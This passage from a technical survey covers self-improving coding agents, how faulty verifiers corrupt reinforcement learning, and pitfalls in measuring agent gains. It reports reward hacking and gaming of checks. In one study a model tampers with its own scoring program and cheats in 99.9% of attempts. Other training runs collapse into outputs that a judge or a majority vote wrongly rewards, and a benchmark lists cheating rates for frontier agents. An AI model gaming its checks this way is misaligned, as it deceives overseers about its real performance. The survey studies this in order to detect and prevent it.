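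SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total. The rate fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, then rose to 53% at the next iteration. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so some of this movement is noise, but the overall rise is too large for noise to explain.

The agent's improvements included a tool that edits part of a file and a tool that finds where Python code defines a name. The gain on 50 LiveCodeBench problems was smaller, from 65% to 71%. These competition problems depend less on finding and editing files, so better tools help less.

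In a separate run on competition mathematics (AIME) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), SICA hardly improved. The main agent often just passed the question to a reasoning sub-agent that used o3-mini, which by itself scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and made it worse. Changing a harness can remove obstacles to using a model's ability, but it helps little once few obstacles remain.

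### Choosing parents by their descendants

SICA and DGM both favour high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that better coders produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption is only weakly true. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they measured the correlation between an agent's selection score and the best result among its descendants as 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM.

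Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4, while agent B passes 9 and its two children pass 12 and 13. DGM would favour A because its own score is higher, whereas HGM would favour B because B and its children together passed 34 of 60 tests (57%), compared with 21 (35%) for A and its children.

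A clade's score could be misleading if it is based on few tests, so HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify rather than always taking the highest score. It represents each clade's success rate as a range of plausible values, draws one value at random from each range, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. This gives agents with few test results some chance of selection.

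HGM also reduces testing. DGM immediately runs up to 60 tests on each working child. HGM runs one test at a time and concentrates on agents that are doing well. After N tests, it has created roughly N^0.6 agents, or about 55 after 800 tests.

The clade score predicted later success much better, with a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench. But these figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller (0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for DGM), while on Polyglot it was larger (0.87, against 0.27 and 0.36).

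Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran all three systems with the same starting agent, models and limit of 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0%, SICA's best agent 50.0%, DGM's 53.3% and HGM's 56.7%. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. HGM's best agent solved only two more tasks than DGM's, so HGM's speed is the stronger result. HGM used 517 hours of processor time, compared with DGM's 1,231, partly because it can modify and test agents in parallel.

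HGM's name also refers to a mathematical result. A system with access to the true long-term value of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, if only the final agent mattered, tests were repeatable and searching for proofs used no resources. HGM only estimates that value from a limited number of benchmark tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

### Basing changes on comparisons

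HGM improved the choice of parent but still based each change on a record of one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept HGM's method of choosing parents and added two ways to compare records already in the archive.

One comparison is between the same agent's attempts at different tasks. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires searching the code, editing a file and running tests. Any of these functions could be faulty. If the agent also fails a task that requires searching but no editing or testing, and one fault caused both failures, the fault must be in the search function. The other comparison is with an agent from a different branch of the archive that attempted the same task. If that agent succeeded, the record of its attempt may show what the failing agent should have done differently. The failing agent then adapts the idea to its own code without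 copying the other agent's source files.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) and HGM each had 200 tests and 24 modifications to improve a starting agent, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the same 60 SWE-bench tasks as before, the starting agent solved 68.3%, HGM's best agent 73.3% and MGM's 78.3%. On a subset of Polyglot, the starting agent solved 50.8%, HGM's best agent 77.9% and MGM's 93.2%. MGM's lead over HGM was only three tasks on SWE-bench but 15.3 percentage points on Polyglot.

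MGM's Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison between agents, so both seem useful. But HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%, more than the version of MGM that lacked only the comparison between agents. This suggests that scores vary by at least a few points between runs, and Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many experiments they could run.

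The harness that MGM evolved on Polyglot also helped on other benchmarks. It raised the success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual. HGM's harness scored 13.3% and 43.3%, respectively. These results are better evidence of general improvement than the Polyglot scores because the search did not use the new benchmarks.

### Tools made during a task

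A much cheaper approach is to improve the agent while it works. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. It adds instructions for writing new tools as small scripts and, after each step, a message prompting the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

One such tool edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard command `sed` gives no warning in that case, so an agent may continue as if the edit had worked. Another tool displays library records stored in an unusual format, which the agent needed for one issue.

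On 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without making tools, 64% with only the initial instructions, and 76% with the instructions and reminders. On all 500 tasks, the gain was smaller, from 70.6% to 75.4%. The method needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks because it often got stuck in a loop instead of making useful tools.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so every task begins with the same agent. It therefore does not meet Zhou and colleagues' reuse criterion, although Xia, Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could save useful tools as skills.

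### How much of the gain comes from a weak start?

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the published scores of several of these systems, which used different models and sets of tasks. The table adds their starting points. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| System | Main change | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
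| SICA | The best agent edits itself | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 53 |
| DGM | Keeps all working versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 200 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| HGM | Chooses parents by descendants | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| HGM, longer run | Same | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| MGM | Compares attempts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| Live-SWE-agent | Makes tools during a task | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

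The largest gains came from the weakest starting agents. MGM's starting agent solved more of the 60 tasks than the best agent from HGM's original experiment, presumably because it used a newer model. Over this period, better models may well have raised scores more than self-modification did.

The three results on all 500 tasks are the most informative because they use the same model. HGM needed 8,000 tests to reach 61.4%. Mini-SWE-agent, a human-written agent of about 100 lines, solved 59.8% without search, and Live-SWE-agent solved 63.0%. HGM also used these 500 tasks to choose its best agent, so its score may be slightly inflated.

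The 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified are a fairer test of HGM. HGM's agent solved 40.1% of them, up from 34.8% for its starting agent. SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. Matching good human design is a real achievement for an automatic system, but the evidence so far does not show that HGM clearly beats it.

### The argument that the learning procedure is the bottleneck

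All these systems change the agent through a procedure that people designed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that such procedures limit how far self-improvement can go. Monitoring and directing one's own learning, which they call metacognitive learning, has three parts: knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. In most self-improving agents, people have made these decisions in advance by choosing the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success.

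Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed procedure to fail when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it. The tasks change, for example, when a method that relies on checking final answers is applied in a field where answers are hard to check. As an example of an agent outgrowing its procedure, they cite Song and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that filtering by a model's own judgement stops helping after a few rounds.

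Two existing systems illustrate the argument. STaR trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a known correct answer, and people decide nearly everything else about the process. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next goal and saves programs for the skills it has learned. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But its method of learning skills never changes, which may limit it on more complex tasks.

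These systems differ in many other ways, and Liu and van der Schaar describe their observations as preliminary. A fixed procedure is not always a bottleneck. The programs that reached superhuman level at chess and Go through self-play used a fixed learning algorithm written by people. They had a perfectly reliable measure of success that was easy to compute, which most programming work lacks. Liu and van der Schaar propose dividing the decisions between people and agents, because an agent with complete control could get trapped in unproductive learning or drift away from what people want.

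### Making the procedure editable

*Hyperagents* replaces DGM's fixed, hand-written step for proposing changes with an editable one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the resulting program a hyperagent. It contains a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the past results and the number of iterations left, and it can change anything in the program, including itself.

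This freedom made little difference in coding. Over five runs of 80 iterations, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to DGM's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM's fixed step was written specifically for coding, so a similar gain without it is still a reasonable result.

The difference was much clearer when the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and when it had to write a reward function, a formula for scoring a simulated robot's movements during training. The table shows median scores on held-out tests.

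| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent, original meta agent only | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagent significantly outperformed every other system except the version of DGM that people had adapted to these tasks. An editable procedure can therefore replace the manual work of redesigning DGM for each new field, which supports Liu and van der Schaar's concern about changes of task.

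The starting scores of zero exaggerate the gains, though. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper decisions because its output was in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. According to one hyperagent's notes, a version that accepted 94% of papers was right 52% of the time, so an agent could score about 0.5 with almost no judgement. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 may come from learning to give a valid answer.

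### Does the improvement procedure transfer?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They gave hyperagents evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent had 50 iterations to improve the task agent but could not change itself. They measured the gain in accuracy from the first task agent to the best one.

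| Parts transferred | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gain, so evolving on the same two tasks was not enough to make a meta agent able to improve agents in a new field.

The evolved meta agents had given themselves better ways to track their work. One wrote code to record every version's score and calculate whether recent versions were improving. Another feature was a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a hyperagent wrote that one version judged papers accurately but too harshly and another was more balanced, so the next should combine the two. It later recorded that a change had overcorrected and made the agent accept nearly everything. These features are not specific to judging papers,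 which probably explains why they also helped with mathematics.

Formatting again complicates the result. All the task agents initially scored at or near zero on mathematics grading, the original one because its answers were in the wrong format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 iterations, while the evolved meta agents succeeded. Fixing the format is a useful skill, but the size of the gain reflects both that fix and learning to grade well.

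A longer comparison suggests that transfer mainly saves time. When the meta agents could also keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The procedure does transfer to a new field, but a hyperagent starting from scratch may develop an equally good one given enough time.

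People chose the hyperagent's tasks and supplied the correct answers, and in the main experiments it could not change the rules for choosing parents or evaluating agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* makes the evaluators editable too, but as described earlier, its apparent lead over a human-engineered system depended on its own grader.

Making more of the harness editable also can't supply ability that the model lacks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) used one frozen model to play text-based games, rewrite the harness for each game, and rewrite the strategy for making those changes. Only an outer layer of code stayed fixed. The system improved progress by 15 to 39 percentage points in four moderately difficult games, but brought no improvement on NetHack, which is much harder. The model made too little progress on NetHack for the scores to show which changes helped.

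## How errors in the check damage training

When a system trains a model on the results of a check, a wrong verdict changes the model's weights. Developers can't easily see what the model learned from it, whereas they can read a faulty edit to a harness. The harm depends on which outputs the check gets wrong and whether the model can learn to produce more of them.

### The verification ceiling

Developers often fine-tune a coding model on programs that another model wrote, keeping only those that pass tests from that same model. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, argue that the tests limit what the trained model can learn, because a correct program that fails them never reaches the training set. They call this limit the verification ceiling.

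In most of their experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programming problems, the candidate solutions and the tests. If V(s) is the share of its tests that solution s passes, the filter kept s when

V(s) ≥ τ.

The usual threshold is τ = 1, so a solution must pass every test. Gureja and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 70,000 of the remaining solutions, 70,000 programs from public competition collections, and a small amount of non-code data. They used the same number of solutions for every filter, so the results depend on which solutions a filter kept, not how many. Each score is an average over three training runs and six benchmarks.

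Better tests produced better models. "Minimal" tests came from the problem description alone. For "structured" tests, the test writer also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and was told to cover edge cases and neglected parts of the code. Structured tests raised pass@1 by 3 points. "Contrastive" tests, each of which had to fail at least one of several candidate solutions, added another point. A tester that reads a solution may copy its faults, as described earlier, but here the benefit evidently outweighed that risk.

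More tests of the same kind helped much less. Using two tests per problem instead of one added 3 points, but requiring solutions to pass three or four lowered the score. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of the hard problems.

Suppose that the expected output is wrong in 2% of tests for easy problems and 20% of tests for hard ones, and that these errors are independent. A correct program then passes all four of its tests 92% of the time on an easy problem but only 41% of the time on a hard one. A filter that keeps only programs that pass every test therefore discards more of the correct programs for hard problems, which shifts the training data towards easy ones.

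Losing hard problems hurts training. With the threshold lowered to 0.6, a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems gave a score 6 points higher than one with 20% hard and 40% easy problems.

A human review confirmed that the tests rejected many good programs. Programmers examined 300 Python samples, 200 that the minimal tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. They judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the rejected programs, 49% passed tests that junior programmers wrote. The model's tests agreed with the experts' tests barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while junior and senior programmers' tests agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.77.

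One remedy is to accept programs that pass most of their tests. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best results in most programming languages, but the benefit depended on test quality. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with minimal tests but raised it by a point with structured ones.

The earlier calculation helps explain the difference. The table shows how often a program for a hard problem gets through the filter, assuming a wrong program passes each weak test 70% of the time and each strong test 30%.

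| | Must pass 4 of 4 | Must pass 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 41% | 82% |
| Wrong program, weak tests | 24% | 65% |
| Wrong program, strong tests | 1% | 8% |
| J with weak tests | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| J with strong tests | 0.40 | 0.74 |

The looser threshold recovers many correct programs and admits few wrong ones when the tests are strong, but when they are weak, it admits about as many extra wrong programs as correct ones.

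A model can also choose the solutions without running any tests. Training on solutions picked by GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave results similar to training on solutions picked with structured tests. Only about a third of the selected data was the same, so model judges and tests seem to select different good programs.

Correct solutions still make better training data than wrong ones. Gureja and colleagues compared training on solutions that passed with training on solutions that failed, using 41,000 samples with the same problems. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. The difference may be modest because both runs also included the same public programs. The choice of problems made a bigger difference, so a filter that removes wrong solutions can do more harm than good if it also discards hard problems.

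A much stronger model supplied the solutions and tests, so the study was not a closed loop. An agent that relied on its own tests would face a similar ceiling, probably a lower one. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning on a fixed set of programs. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new outputs and adapts to whatever the check rewards, so the kind of error matters much more.

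### Random errors mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors depend only on whether an output is correct, so the model can't learn to cause or avoid them.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems, using the GRPO method described earlier, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows pass@1 on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

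| J | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The model improved whenever J was positive, even when the check rejected 70% of correct programs. At J = 0 it barely changed, and at J = −0.1 it lost nearly all its ability.

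This fits the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for a simplified version of GRPO. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a given problem, then

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Every other factor is positive, so J alone determines whether p rises or falls. As long as J is positive, p should eventually approach 1, just as it would with a perfect check, only more slowly. The experiment doesn't test this prediction, because training stopped well before the scores could converge. Many training methods also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the equation settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so random errors would lower the final result too.

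The equation also suggests why false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at J = 0.3. When p is 0.13, σ is about 0.19 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.44 if they are all false acceptances, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections. The two speeds are equal at p = 0.5, and above that false rejections slow learning more. Accepting wrong programs is therefore especially harmful on problems the model usually fails, which are also the ones where it has most to learn.

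Other studies suggest that a positive J does not guarantee successful training. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It still scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4.

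Results from Qwen models need particular caution. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards amount to a check with a J of zero, which should not have helped. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. If so, its gains from unreliable rewards are weak evidence of how other models would respond to them.

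### Repeated errors that the model does not exploit

Errors in real tests are systematic rather than random. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program once will normally accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out during training.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The experiment used five pairs of 400-step runs.

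The weaker tests mainly made training look more successful than it was. The copy trained with them earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other copy, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 tasks from outside the training set, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower.

Some of the extra reward came from faults in the larger test set, which rejected some correct programs. But an audit found that about 48% of the suspect programs were wrong, so training did reward bugs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was suspect.

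The model apparently did not learn to produce more of these bugs. The share of rewarded programs that contained them did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one that earned the reward. Two other small models gave similar results on most of these measurements.

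The evidence that such errors are harmless is limited because neither copy learned much. Both improved by less than 3 points on the held-out tasks, and the data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a quarter of the gain. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might also learn to exploit the weak tests.

Repeated errors can do more harm when they come from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment that used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A standard correction for noisy rewards did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question. An agent that writes both its code and its tests is likely to face this kind of error, as in the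 login example.

### Errors that the model can exploit

An error is exploitable if the check accepts wrong outputs that share some feature, and the model produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Such an error can be very rare at first. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and one attempt in 100 has a feature that makes the check accept it whether or not it is correct. The check is wrong on only about 1% of attempts, and J is about 0.99. But the check accepts about ten wrong attempts with the feature for every correct attempt, so training mostly reinforces the feature.

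The habit can then spread. A solution to one problem rarely solves another, but the same feature may pass the check on every problem, including those the model used to solve correctly.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested how errors in the check affect training by adding known errors to a reliable check for simple arithmetic tasks. With one exploitable error, pass@1 finished at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the correct check. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third error, which had a feature that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the feature appeared at the start of training and how much reward it brought compared with the model's other attempts.

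*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* points out that these outcomes are hard to predict from a check's overall error rate or from J. Neither number shows whether the errors follow a pattern a model could learn. J is still useful for random errors, and for recognising a check that has stopped distinguishing between outputs, such as the evaluator described earlier that passed everything. But a high J before training doesn't show that a check is safe to train against.

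Similar collapses have occurred with ordinary checks. In one study in the survey, a model trained on mathematics with another model as judge, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In a coding experiment, a model could interfere with the program that scored it. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems honestly. Some of its early attempts to cheat had failed, and it had gone back to normal solutions for a while, so a period without cheating does not prove that a check is secure.

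Errors in the check do not always lead to collapse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though all of them had the opportunity. A weaker model may never produce the feature that the check wrongly rewards, and a model that can earn plenty of reward without cheating has less to gain from it.

Developers can look for exploitable errors before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends testing the check with deliberately wrong outputs. In the paper's small experiments, faulty checks kept rewards high while few answers were correct. Such testing can't find every problem, because a model in training will produce outputs that nobody thought to test. A check may also become less reliable as the model improves. In one comparison from the survey, a model judge caught 68% of the wrong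 answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Training on the model's own majority answer

If no outside check is available, a model can answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

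At first this worked well. The model's average accuracy on three held-out competition benchmarks roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, it reached about the same level as a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

When the model trained on the DAPO dataset, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. An answer that never changes always matches the majority of the model's attempts, so it earns the maximum reward without solving anything. Longer training on an easier dataset led to a similar collapse.

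The early gains are harder to interpret because the same model improved with random rewards in the study described above. The evidence for the collapse is much broader. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with four methods that reward a model for being confident, mostly using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Nearly every setting led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run with majority voting, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

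He and colleagues also explain mathematically why majority voting can't keep improving a model. Let m be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a question. If training on that answer ran to its optimum, the new probability m′ would satisfy

m′ / (1 − m′) = e^(1/β) · m / (1 − m),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. In practice, each update goes only part of the way. But as long as the majority answer stays the same, repeated updates push its probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. At best, the model learns to give on the first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. The collapse on DAPO was worse than this because the majority answers themselves changed.

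Most rewards can also be correct when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that, of 32 answers, one is correct, three give the same wrong number, and the other 28 are all different and wrong. The vote picks the wrong number. The rewards are right for 28 of the 32 answers, because those 28 are wrong and get no reward, but the three answers that do get a reward are also wrong. On this question, J is about −0.1. At the start of one experiment in the survey, 92% of the rewards were correct, but the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions.

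The average score can hide such losses, as it did in the earlier example of misread tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority training made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gain it for only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

Majority voting is safer when the model trains on a small set of problems. He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the reward. They argue that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, whereas training on a large set changes its general behaviour. The method is therefore useful for adapting a model to a particular set of questions, but less promising for an agent that must keep learning from new tasks.

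Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The other was to collect majority answers from the original model once and keep using them. This gave stable training and results comparable to those from continually updated votes, so the updates seem to have added little. But bootstrapping would require the improved model's answers to provide better training than the original model's.

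Almost all this evidence comes from mathematics, where it is easy to see whether two answers match. Two correct programs can look different, so a vote on code has to compare what the programs do, as ZeroCoder did with some success.

Not every self-generated reward leads to collapse. He and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions by following a checking prompt. Around step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it started to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, which is debatable because the model still gave the verdict. The important difference from voting is that the model had to check whether the calculation reached the target.

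### How far a little outside checking helps

A small number of reliable answers can prevent much of this damage. The simplest way to use them is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other benchmarks was also close to its best. Stopping there preserves the early gains but doesn't allow the model to improve further.

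A system can also use correct answers during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained correct answers for a few selected problems and used majority answers for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the system chose the problems carefully, but not if it chose them at random. Selection matters because a correct answer changes nothing when the majority is already right.

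*JURY-RL* (2026) used a proof checker, Lean, instead of human answers. Attempts that give the majority answer earn a reward only if Lean verifies a proof that the answer is correct. If the system can't find a proof, it discards the majority answer and gives substitute rewards that average zero, so that an unproved consensus doesn't receive credit. One of the three models trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, which included code generation as well as mathematics, compared with 35.56 after training with correct answers.

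Even this check was imperfect, because the system first has to translate the question and answer into a formal statement. Errors in that translation meant that only 84.5% of the answers it approved were right, which was apparently good enough. In another study in the survey, only about 25% to 39% of the answers approved by a tool-based check were right. Yet using that check to give some votes more weight improved on majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using it to discard answers completely made results worse. Gureja and colleagues similarly found that a strict filter can waste much of the benefit of an imperfect check.

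Exploitable errors require much more outside checking. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a reliable check at every tenth step kept the model from levelling off below its potential. Preventing a complete collapse required the reliable check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty check rewarded. For these errors, repairing the faulty check will probably take less work than compensating for it.

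ZeroCoder gained a good deal from only ten problems with known answers, so people may not need to check most of an agent's work. But 20% of a large training set can still be a lot of problems, and *JURY-RL* depends on turning each question into a precise statement, which is hard for a vague bug report.

### The missing evidence on long agent tasks

None of the experiments in this section varied the errors in the check while training an agent to work through a repository for hundreds of steps. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how such errors affect agents. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most concerned mathematics. Self-play SWE-RL trained on whole repositories but did not compare reliable tests with faulty ones.

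Long tasks may be more vulnerable because honest success is rarer, which makes a false acceptance more valuable to the model, and because an agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to affect its own check. But a long run also leaves a detailed record, which gives developers more opportunity to notice cheating. Without training experiments, it is hard to judge which matters more.

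Researchers have measured how often finished agents cheat. In the December 2026 results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates vary too much for cheating to be a fixed property of agents in general, but they don't show whether faulty checks in training caused it. Task design also matters. In a separate test of 13 leading models that Gupta and Joshi cite, better protection of the grading programs reduced cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

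## Testing whether the agent has improved and whether gains compound

Rewards can rise during training while a model gets worse, and benchmark scores can mislead in a similar way after training. An agent may score higher without having improved, because it made more attempts, used more computation, had prior exposure to the test tasks or was lucky.

### How a score rises without a better agent

The simplest way to raise a score without improving the agent is to allow extra attempts. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time, so a benchmark that counts any success would more than double its score. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-evolving" for a system that can revise its program up to three times and submit each version to an online judge with hidden tests. Only the program changes,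 so a gain over a single attempt reflects more work on that problem, not a change in the agent.

An agent can also use more compute on one attempt, for example by reasoning for longer or by writing several patches and choosing between them. This may be worth the money, but the original agent might have done just as well with the same amount of compute.

Familiarity with the tasks is harder to rule out. The model may have seen them in its original training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers may also use the same or related tasks to generate changes to the agent, choose among those changes and report the final score. An agent that has only adapted to one benchmark can then appear to have improved in general.

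### The best of twenty equal agents

Luck in selection can mislead even when every individual test is fair. Suppose a system produces 20 variants of an agent, none of them better than the original. Each variant solves every task half the time, and the system tests each one once on the same 50 tasks. The standard error of a variant's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points.

The best of the 20 variants scores 63% on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least one scores 60% or more. Comparing the best variant's score with the original agent's true rate of 50% would show a false gain of about 13 points. The table shows how this gain depends on the number of variants and tasks.

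| Variants tested | Tasks | Average score of the best variant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 63 |
| 80 | 50 | 67 |
| 20 | 500 | 54 |

The top-scoring variant would average 50% again on new tasks. In practice, chance often inflates the best score less than this, because an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. If each variant solved half the tasks 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the best score among 20 variants would average about 58%.

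Selection is still useful when the variants differ in ability. The top scorer is then probably one of the better agents, but its score overstates how good it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores, described earlier, may be an example.

### A sound experiment

A fair comparison of an old agent with a new one has five parts:

1. Freeze both agents. Save their prompts, memory, tools and weights, and let neither one learn during the test.
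2. Give them equal budgets, with the same number of attempts, the same time limit and the same spending on computation. If only the harness changed, use the same model too.
3. Use unseen tasks, which played no part in proposing or choosing the changes. Ideally, people write them after both agents are finished.
4. Repeat the runs, because the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.
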